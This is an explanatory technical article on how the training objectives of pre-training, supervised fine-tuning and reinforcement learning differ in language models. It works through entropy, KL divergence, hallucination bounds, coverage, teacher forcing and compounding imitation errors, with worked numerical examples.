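# How the objectives of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in language models

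## Language models as probability distributions, and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in several stages, which differ mainly in their objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. In pre-training, by far the largest stage, the network learns to predict existing text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate responses that developers have chosen as examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more probable.

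Researchers disagree on how far pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) are separate kinds of learning rather than one kind applied to different data. The answer bears on how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, whether RL can add new abilities, and what goes wrong when the score used in RL is a poor measure of quality. Comparing the objectives requires a few definitions from probability and information theory.

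### Tokens, prompts and responses

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The open model that Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* has a vocabulary of 128,896 entries, which is a typical size. Given the tokens so far, the network produces a probability for each entry being the next token. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again. This procedure is usually called autoregressive, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

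The text that a user supplies is the prompt, written x. The token sequence that a model or a person writes after it is the response, written y. A response has a probability too, and it follows from the token probabilities by multiplication:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The symbol π stands for the policy, which is what RL researchers call the model when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The last token in the product is a special marker that ends the response. Suppose that, after some prompt, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "George", 0.8 to "Bush" after "George", and 0.9 to the end marker after "George Bush". The response "George Bush" then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

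This product is exact because it follows from the chain rule of probability. A network trained only to predict next tokens therefore already defines a distribution over whole responses. Training methods that score whole responses and those that score single tokens both adjust this distribution.

Software can also use a setting called temperature to reshape the distribution before drawing a token. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 during RL training and at 0.6 when they monitored the model on two tests. Users and testers may therefore see responses drawn from a somewhat different distribution than the one that training adjusted.

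Products of many small numbers quickly become too small for a computer to store, so training code works with log-probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. With natural logarithms, the example above gives −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. A log-probability is never positive, and it is zero only when the probability is 1.

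### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities built from log-probabilities recur in every account of language-model training. For a distribution p, the entropy is the average negative log-probability that p gives to its own samples:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

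Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution q, here the model. It is the average negative log-probability that q gives to samples from p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Lowering the cross-entropy on a body of text raises the probability that the model gives to that text, an approach statisticians call maximum likelihood. Liu and colleagues report that the cross-entropy falls to roughly 1.7 per token by the end of pre-training. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual in training code, the model gave each token that actually came next a probability of about 0.18 on average (as a geometric mean), which is high for a choice among 128,896 candidates. A passage of 1,000 tokens at the same average would have a probability of only about 10⁻⁷³⁸, so people don't usually compute the product directly.

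The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between the two:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. People often call it a distance, but it is not a true metric, as Lambert points out. The main reason is that swapping the two distributions changes its value.

A pair of coins is enough to show this. Let the target be a fair coin, and let the model give heads a probability of 0.99 and tails 0.01. The forward KL, KL(target || model), averages over the target's samples:

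0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ 1.61

The reverse KL, KL(model || target), averages over the model's own samples:

0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64

Forward KL averages over outcomes drawn from the target, so tails comes up half the time, and each time adds a large penalty because the model gave it almost no probability. Reverse KL averages over outcomes drawn from the model, which are hardly ever tails, so underestimating tails adds little to the total. If the model gave tails zero probability, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would rise only to 0.69. Forward KL is therefore high when the model leaves out outcomes that the target produces, while reverse KL is high when the model produces outcomes that are rare under the target.

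The two directions also require different information to estimate. Estimating the forward KL requires samples from the target, and a text corpus provides plenty. Estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the model and the target's probability for each one. Nobody can look up the "true" probability of a sentence, so developers cannot directly measure the reverse KL from a language model to human writing. The reverse KL between two language models is easy to estimate by sampling responses from one and computing their log-probabilities under both.

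For the same reason, we cannot tell from a measured cross-entropy how far a model is from its target. Part of the 1.7 in the Instella-MoE run is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain under a perfect model, and the rest is the forward KL. No one knows how large each part is, but this does not affect training, because the entropy of the text does not depend on the model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use this fact to show that maximum likelihood and minimising the forward KL are the same problem.

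### What a gradient step does to the probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one real number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Since an exponential is always positive, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, however small the number may become.

Training changes the network by gradient steps. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the objective with respect to every weight, and a step moves each weight a little in the direction that improves the objective. For the softmax layer the derivatives are simple. The log-probability of token k is zₖ minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and differentiating gives

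- 1 − pₖ for the logit of token k itself;
- −pᵢ for the logit of every other token i.

A gradient step that raises the log-probability of one token therefore raises its logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a step of size 1 to raise the last one, far larger than any real step, increases its logit by 0.9 and decreases the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The new probabilities are about 0.30, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.27.

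The push is larger when the token was less expected. A token with probability 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, and one with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing more from text it already predicts well. If the objective lowers a token's probability instead, every sign flips. The token's own logit falls and the other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the lost probability goes disproportionately to the alternatives that were already likely.

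A real network computes the logits for every prompt from the same weights, so training cannot set each logit independently. A step that improves one answer will also change answers that were not in the training example, sometimes improving them (generalisation) and sometimes making them worse (forgetting).

### The order of the stages

Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The usual order is:

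1. pre-training on a broad corpus;
2. mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more selective mixture;
3. SFT on demonstrations, meaning responses supplied as examples by people or by other models;
4. RL, in which either a reward model or a verifier scores the model's own responses.

A reward model is a network trained on human or AI judgements to give a response a single score, and a verifier is a program or rule that checks whether a response is correct. Many developers put direct preference optimisation (DPO) between SFT and RL. DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retraces the later stages for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, and lists the objective of each. Mid-training used cross-entropy, SFT used cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens alone, DPO used a loss on these response pairs, and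 RL used a policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of sampled responses according to their reward.

Few developers publish how much training data they use. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage of Olmo 3 7B Think | Material | Amount |
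|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text with added maths, code and question answering | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | 50 billion tokens |
| SFT | Responses with reasoning, mostly from other models | 45.4 billion tokens |
| DPO | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 150,000 pairs |
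| RL | Prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and chat | About 100,000 prompts |

The SFT figure is about 0.75 per cent of the tokens before it, and this overstates how much text the model learns to imitate. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model whose SFT stage builds on this one, notes that its own total, derived from the 45.4 billion, includes masked tokens such as prompts, which are excluded from the loss. The proportion is also small for SmolLM3, another open model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) cites 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training (SFT and everything after it) and 37.5 billion unique tokens during it, or about a third of 1 per cent.

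RL has no comparable token count because the dataset contains prompts and the model generates the responses. In the first of their two RL stages, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step, for 1,400 steps. This produced roughly 717,000 responses, each up to 16,384 tokens long, from only 29,800 prompts.

Comparing the stages by amount of data understates how much computation RL uses. After the first release of the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL for another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 4,700 processor-days. By their figures, the model's initial pre-training phase took about 40,700 processor-days. The extra RL alone used about 12 per cent as much processor time, even though its set of prompts was tiny compared with the pre-training corpus.

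The stages also overlap, and SFT can be skipped. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contains instruction data and reasoning traces, added to prepare the model for post-training, and Instella-MoE's pre-training mixture already includes text in the style of SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model (the model before any post-training), without SFT. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats this sequence of stages as one of several possible designs. It proposes a common formulation for fixed and generated data, so that developers can vary the mix and timing of the two without a separate algorithm for each stage.

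*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates how post-training changes the distribution by comparing two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and then produces scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models put high probability on the right name, but they assign different probabilities to everything that could come after it, including the end marker.

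Responses of that length are too long to work through by hand, so a much smaller example is useful. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with probability 0.3 and "I am not sure" with probability 0.1. We treat each answer as if it were a single token and assume that no other answer is possible. The first answer is correct, the second is a common mistake, and the third expresses uncertainty. Web text may repeat the mistake, a person writing demonstrations would probably supply only the correct answer, and whoever designs a reward has to decide how to score an honest "I am not sure".

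## The pre-training objective and what it rewards

In pre-training, a developer adjusts the network to lower a single number, the cross-entropy of the model on a corpus. For a text y of n tokens the loss is

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all n positions, and the training software averages it over the corpus. At every position the model receives the actual preceding text from the corpus, never a continuation of its own. Researchers call this arrangement teacher forcing.

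### Where the loss is lowest

Let p be the distribution of text from which the corpus is a sample. The loss on a text is −log π(y), so its average over p is the cross-entropy H(p, π). Rearranging the definition of the KL divergence splits this in two:

H(p, π) = H(p) + KL(p || π)

Training cannot change H(p), the entropy of the data distribution p, so any reduction in the loss reduces the forward KL divergence from the data to the model by the same amount. The loss reaches its minimum only when the model's distribution π equals p.

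The gradient of the softmax layer leads to the same result for a single token. If token i follows a given prefix with frequency pᵢ, the average push on its logit is

pᵢ(1 − πᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ)πᵢ = pᵢ − πᵢ

Pre-training pushes a token's probability up when the model underestimates it, down when the model overestimates it, and in neither direction when it equals the token's frequency in the data.

Strictly, this describes training on unlimited text. A real corpus is finite, and a model that reproduced its documents word for word would have a lower loss on them than p. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that developers typically make no more than one pass over the corpus. Most steps then use text new to the model, which keeps the average update close to the formula.

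### Frequency and truth

Suppose that the corpus answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time, "Sydney" 30 per cent and "I am not sure" 10 per cent. A model that matches these frequencies has a loss of

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.3 log 0.3 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A more truthful model, which answers "Canberra" with probability 0.98 and gives each of the others 0.01, has a loss of about 1.85. The difference of 0.96 is its forward KL from the corpus. Further pre-training on this corpus would make it less truthful:

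| Answer | Share in the corpus | Truthful model | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.38 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.01 | +0.29 |
| I am not sure | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.09 |

If a model gave "Sydney" a probability of zero and the word then appeared in the text, the loss would be infinite. Softmax rules out an exact zero, but the loss still has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. A model with a low loss therefore assigns some probability to everything that appears in the corpus with any regularity, including mistakes, insults and spam.

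The pre-training loss does not depend on whether a statement is true, because every token adds its negative log-probability to the same sum. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by rewriting the gradient of the loss as a policy gradient. The reward is 1/π for the token in the corpus, where π is the probability the model gives that token, and zero for every other token. However, the model learns frequencies that depend on the preceding text. If encyclopedias nearly always name Canberra as Australia's capital and forum posts often name Sydney, a model with low loss will give different answers after text in the two styles.

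A developer's preferences affect pre-training through the choice of corpus. If the developer gives each document a weight, the model with the lowest loss matches the reweighted frequencies. For example, a filter that removed two out of every three pages naming Sydney would change the proportions from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The selective mid-training mixture that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 likewise changes the frequencies the model is trained to match while keeping the same objective.

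Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how closely a trained network can follow the frequencies in its data. They trained small models to find the parity of a string of bits, represented as the product of a list of 1s and −1s. Some solutions in the data were long and included every intermediate product, while the others gave only the final answer. The models soon learned the long solutions but could only guess when they wrote a short one. They wrote long solutions about as often as these appeared in the data. When a quarter of the solutions in the data were long, sampling at temperature 1 therefore gave the right answer 62.5 per cent of the time, because the models were always right when they wrote a long solution and right half the time when they wrote a short one.

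The same models did no better than chance under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding began to work only when long solutions made up more than about a third of the data. This is because every long solution starts with the first bit, and so do half of the short ones, by luck. If long solutions have a share q, the chance that a solution continues after that first token is 2q / (1 + q), which exceeds one half only when q is above one third. Below that share, the models contained the correct method, but greedy decoding never used it until Tsilivis and colleagues applied RL with a reward for correctness.

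### Why a calibrated model makes errors

The "Sydney" error comes from the corpus. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue from five premises that pre-training would lead to errors even if every statement in the corpus were true.

1. All plausible texts divide into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and the corpus contains only valid ones.
2. Any language model can serve as a test of validity. The test passes a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.
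3. On some subjects the test must often fail. Given a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors about birthdays that the corpus never mentions, no method can tell them apart.
4. The model is calibrated, in the sense that the total probability it gives to texts above the threshold is close to their total share in the data. The gap is written δ.
5. There are far fewer valid texts than errors. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates.

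From these they derive a lower bound on how often the model writes errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (failure rate of the test) − |V| / |E| − δ

The test can fail by passing an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each error that it passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it passes a tenth of all errors, the model must write errors at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the valid texts in the data, a calibrated model also places about a tenth of its probability below the threshold. Few texts are valid, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that tenth falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each case covers only half of the mixture.

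Premise 4 is the one that depends on the training objective. Kalai and colleagues multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is still 1. They show that the slope of the cross-entropy at s = 1 has exactly the size δ. If δ were not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so a model that has finished training and is flexible enough to make that change should have a δ near zero. This is the same calculation as the push pᵢ − πᵢ, applied to a group of texts instead of one token. Their paper also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pre-trained model was well calibrated and the model after RL was less so.

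Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They use the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the corpus contains no answer to the next question. The model can only guess at such a question, and it guesses instead of responding "I don't know" because, for questions like these, dates are more common in the corpus than admissions of ignorance. A singleton rate of 20 per cent for birthdays therefore implies errors on at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions.

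The exact theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 log N) / √N for N examples. This correction reduces the guaranteed error rate from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent with a million examples, and to about 18 per cent with a hundred million.

Several objections limit what the argument proves, and Kalai and colleagues raise most of them. A model that exactly matched an error-free corpus would be calibrated and make no errors. The bound would still hold, because the model's validity test would hardly ever fail. Calibration alone therefore does not produce errors. The conclusion also requires that a corpus of realistic size leave some facts unsettled. Kalai and Vempala (2023) presented an earlier version of the theorem under the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which overstates the result.

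A language model also does not have to be calibrated. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Its cross-entropy would be very high, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

The theorem on arbitrary facts also leaves many real errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pre-training to cause errors about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of published books, or about systematic ones such as arithmetic. Models have made many errors of both kinds, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to models that represent the task badly. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1,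 which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. The framework also sorts every response into right, wrong or "I don't know", so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one.

I would take the argument as sound for the case it covers, rare facts without a pattern, and as a weaker guide elsewhere.

### Coverage

Developers usually measure progress in pre-training by cross-entropy, but a lower cross-entropy does not always give a better starting point for later training. Chen and colleagues explain this with coverage, the probability the model gives to good responses. They consider best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. This works only if the N responses are likely to include a good one.

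They define the coverage profile as the chance that a response y, drawn from the data's distribution p, is at least N times less probable under the model:

Cov_N = P[p(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N]

The profile measures missing coverage, so lower is better. It uses the same ratio as the forward KL, but records how often the ratio is large instead of averaging its logarithm. For the truthful model of Australia's capital, the ratios are about 0.6 for "Canberra", 30 for "Sydney" and 10 for "I am not sure", so Cov₂₀ is 0.3. The example also shows that coverage of the corpus is useful only when the corpus contains the responses worth finding, as Chen and colleagues assume it does.

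The forward KL, which is an average, can be infinite even when the profile, which measures the tail, is small. For example, if an outcome has a true probability of 0.01, there is a 60 per cent chance that it never appears in a sample of 50 observations. If it doesn't appear, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero and the forward KL is infinite. Yet the profile is only 0.01 for any N above about 1, because the model misses one case in a hundred.

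The gap widens as responses get longer. The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues derive a rule in which the number of samples needed to reduce the failure rate to ε grows like exp(KL / ε). For a KL of 10 nats and an ε of one half, this gives about 500 million samples, which is far too pessimistic if a few unlearnable responses contribute most of the KL. In one experiment, they trained models to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. The final KL grew in proportion to path length, but the final coverage profile did not change.

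Their main theorem explains why next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage anyway. Whenever the model gives a training response N times less probability than p does, it loses log N of log-likelihood relative to p. If the network can represent p, the maximum-likelihood model fits the training set at least as well as p does, so it cannot have many such responses. The resulting bound on the profile does not depend explicitly on length, and part of it shrinks as N grows.

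A second graph experiment shows that cross-entropy can improve while coverage gets worse. Each puzzle had four valid paths, and the demonstrations followed one of them. One rule determined that path in 90 per cent of the puzzles, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10 per cent. The model could not tell which kind of puzzle it had. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but the coverage profile improved only until about halfway through and then worsened, as the model assigned less probability to the demonstrated paths in the rarer kind of puzzle.

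A simplified version of this puzzle shows the mechanism. Suppose the model has narrowed the answer to two paths, one correct 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and has to divide its probability between them. Matching these frequencies gives a KL of 0.33 nats, against 0.69 for an even split. It also succeeds more often with one attempt, 82 per cent of the time against 50. With five attempts the even split does better, finding the right path in 97 per cent of puzzles against 94. The better distribution therefore depends on the number of attempts, which cross-entropy does not take into account. In the experiment itself, Chen and colleagues found that KL and coverage predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, and that coverage predicted it better for large N.

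These experiments used small networks on artificial puzzles, where the experimenters knew p. Nobody knows p for real text, so developers cannot measure the coverage profile directly. To choose among saved versions of a model, Chen and colleagues instead propose picking the one for which the other versions least often assign at least N times as much probability to held-out text. They prove that coverage is necessary for best-of-N, but they leave open the minimum that RL requires. Studies of how often real models succeed in repeated attempts provide more direct evidence on that question.

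### Training on correct prefixes

A separate objection concerns teacher forcing, in which the model always continues correct text during training, whereas in use it continues its own output. If it makes an error on 1 per cent of tokens, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87 per cent. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider this criticism superficial because it assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and fails only during generation. A program that detected errors and backtracked could correct such failures. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks teacher forcing does not produce an accurate next-token predictor.

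Bachmann and Nagarajan use the example of a graph in which several arms extend from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm, and the response is the path between them. Choosing the first node after the centre requires looking ahead to the end of the arm, but each later node can be found by looking up a single connection from the node before it. Because teacher forcing supplies the correct previous node, the model can fit all the later nodes this way without representing the whole arm. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

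The models learned to predict the later nodes perfectly but chose the first one at random. With two arms and a path of five nodes, the loss is log 2 on the first node and almost zero on the others. This averages about 0.14 nats per token, even though the model is wrong half the time. The correct solution still minimizes the loss, as derived above, but training did not reach it.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use that can make one early mistake lead to many more. Exposure bias cannot be the original cause of the models' failure at the path-finding task, because they failed even when they were given correct prefixes during testing. Reversing the path so that the model starts from the named end made the task easy. Models trained to predict all the nodes without seeing the correct earlier ones solved the task in 5 of 15 experiments.

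Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then showed that models trained with teacher forcing can learn the task. When he kept each arm's connections together and in order, and put the question before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. When he shuffled the connections individually, no runs succeeded, regardless of where he put the question. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how the prompt presents the graph.

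Frydenlund also trained models to predict only the first node, which removes the easy tokens, and they still failed. This rules out the idea that the easy tokens simply crowd out the hard one. It is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's position that the later nodes would have taught the model about the arm if lookup had not made them uninformative. Frydenlund did find that a different kind of network, one that reads the whole input in both directions, solves the task consistently in some settings. But his results do not refute the objection for the standard left-to-right model with shuffled connections.

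## Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pre-training loss and applies it to prompts paired with demonstrations. For a prompt x and a demonstration y of n tokens, the loss is

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning also keeps teacher forcing, and lowering its loss again lowers the forward KL divergence, now from the demonstrations to the model and for each prompt separately. It differs from pre-training in which tokens count toward the loss, how the software averages them, and the conditions of training.

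### What changes from pre-training

The batch sizes and learning rates below are typical values from Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on post-training.

| | Pre-training | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution to match | Text | Responses, given a prompt |
| Tokens in the loss | All | Usually the response only |
| Data | Trillions of tokens | Often about a million prompts |
| Passes over the data | Usually one at most | One or several |
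| Sequences per step | 1,024 to 2,048 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Starting weights | Random | The pre-trained model |

A template turns each conversation into one token sequence, with markers that separate system instructions, user messages and the assistant's responses. The training software usually gives the system and user tokens a weight of zero in the loss, which developers call masking. These tokens still serve as context for the response. The log-probability of a prompt x and response y together is log π(x) + log π(y | x), and masking drops the first term, so the model learns to answer prompts without learning to write them. For conversations with several turns, Lambert describes training on either the last response only or every assistant response.

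Responses differ in length, so the way the software averages the loss affects how much each response counts. If it divides the total loss by the total number of tokens, every token counts equally, and a 1,000-token response has a hundred times the weight of a 10-token one. If it averages within each response first, the two responses count equally. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a general loss with a weight for each response and another for each token. In this loss, averaging by response amounts to setting the response weight to 1 divided by the response's length.

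The loss can weight all tokens equally or be averaged over the tokens in each response, and this choice changes which distribution minimizes it. Suppose a prompt has two demonstrations, one of 100 tokens and one of 400. With equal token weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives each demonstration a probability of 0.5. With averaging by response, the demonstrations' token weights are 1/100 and 1/400, and the loss is lowest when their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The model then learns to write the short response more often than the demonstrators did.

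SFT datasets are small enough for developers to train on them several times. Most prompts have a single demonstration, so the training loss is lowest when the model assigns that demonstration a probability of 1. With repeated passes, the loss on held-out demonstrations eventually rises, but OpenAI found that people preferred the responses of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, after further passes.

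The result of SFT depends heavily on what the model already predicted. The minimum of the loss does not depend on the starting weights, but SFT normally stops well before reaching it, and at Lambert's typical values the learning rate is a thirtieth of the pre-training rate. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before any fine-tuning, four models already gave the tokens in demonstrations of mathematical reasoning a mean probability between 0.76 and 0.81.

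### What one demonstration teaches

Take a single demonstration that answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra". The model currently gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the pushes on their logits are

- 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 for "Canberra";
- −0.3 for "Sydney";
- −0.1 for "I am not sure".

A step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.741, 0.184 and 0.075, and a second step on the same demonstration changes them to 0.812, 0.129 and 0.059.

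The loss has no term for how bad an alternative is, so it lowers the probabilities of false and harmless answers by the same rule. If the probabilities of "Sydney" and "I am not sure" were swapped, the honest answer would be pushed down more. A correct answer in different words, such as "It's Canberra", would also become less likely. In a long demonstration, the digit that gives the final result has the same weight as a word like "therefore".

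Cross-entropy also cannot rank demonstrations. Suppose a careful annotator answers "Canberra" and a careless one answers "Sydney". The combined target is then 0.5 for each city. Training on this pair makes the model less accurate, because the average pushes are −0.1 for "Canberra", +0.2 for "Sydney" and −0.1 for "I am not sure".

A developer who knows that the demonstrated answer "Sydney" is wrong can delete that demonstration or reduce its weight. Any positive weight still raises the probability of "Sydney" relative to answers that nobody demonstrated, including "I am not sure". A negative weight would lower it, but the loss would have no minimum, because a log-probability can fall without limit. Methods that use negative weights need some other constraint and are already close to RL.

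### Whether imitation errors compound

The worry about training on correct prefixes is older than language models. Robotics researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning: a learner sees the situations that an expert met and learns to predict the expert's action in each. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the errors of such a learner can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

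J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost, T is the number of steps, each of which costs at most 1, and ε is the learner's error rate in situations that the expert would meet. T is squared because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps. After a mistake, the learner may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and may then go wrong at every remaining step.

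With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, independent errors would average 0.1 mistakes per attempt, while the bound is 10. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which each output has two possible values, and one error makes every later output wrong until a second error reverses it. For the same numbers, the formula for this example gives 4.7 mistakes, about half the bound.

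In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with these answers added to the dataset. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the extra error grows only in proportion to T. DAgger needs an expert who can continue the learner's flawed attempts, but an ordinary SFT dataset contains only finished demonstrations.

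Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the square comes from the older analysis and does not apply to behaviour cloning with the log loss under fairly general conditions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall in expected reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. If a response is either right or wrong, R is 1. In that case, with a million candidate policies, a δ of 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the learner would be right at most 1.4 percentage points less often than the expert, whether responses had 100 tokens or 10,000. Real networks have far more than a million possible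 settings, so the example only illustrates the form of the bound.

The proof considers whole responses instead of single steps. Minimising the log loss is maximum likelihood over complete sequences, so it limits the chance that the learner's response differs from the expert's anywhere. The learner and expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them generates the response. One disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R. Ross and Bagnell's bound remains valid, but it uses only the error rate per step and allows for the most harmful arrangement of errors.

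The result depends on three conditions:

1. The total reward has a fixed range. If every token earned its own reward, R would grow with length.
2. The same weights serve every step, as in a transformer, so that longer tasks do not require more policies to choose from.
3. The learner can represent the expert exactly.

People who write demonstrations vary their wording, so they are not deterministic experts. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound that falls more slowly, as 1/√n, but still does not grow with length when the total reward has a fixed range.

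Experiments by Foster and colleagues support the theory in two tasks, but less clearly in a third, which is the task most like text generation. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between learner and expert did not grow significantly with length. The gap did grow when a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex for longer sequences, and their measurements of the experts' weights are consistent with that explanation.

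The third condition may not hold for SFT. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot represent their target, which they note may happen when a weak student is trained on a powerful teacher's output. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of difference between distributions that, unlike KL, is always finite. Next-token training can end with an error on the order of the best available model's error multiplied by the length of the response. Ignoring constant factors, a best possible error of 0.001 could become about 0.5 over 500 tokens.

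Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every loss summed over tokens has this weakness in the worst case. A known statistical method avoids it but requires an impractical optimisation. The two theories attribute compounding errors more to the learner's limited capacity than to imitation itself. Since larger models write many of the demonstrations for smaller ones, error probably grows somewhat with length in practice, though neither theory predicts how much.

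### Demonstrating facts the model does not know

SFT can also do harm even when every demonstration is correct. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that demonstrating facts a model has not learned trains it to make up answers. For example, if an annotator gives a person's birthday and the model has not learned that date, the demonstration is effectively an example of naming a date without any basis.

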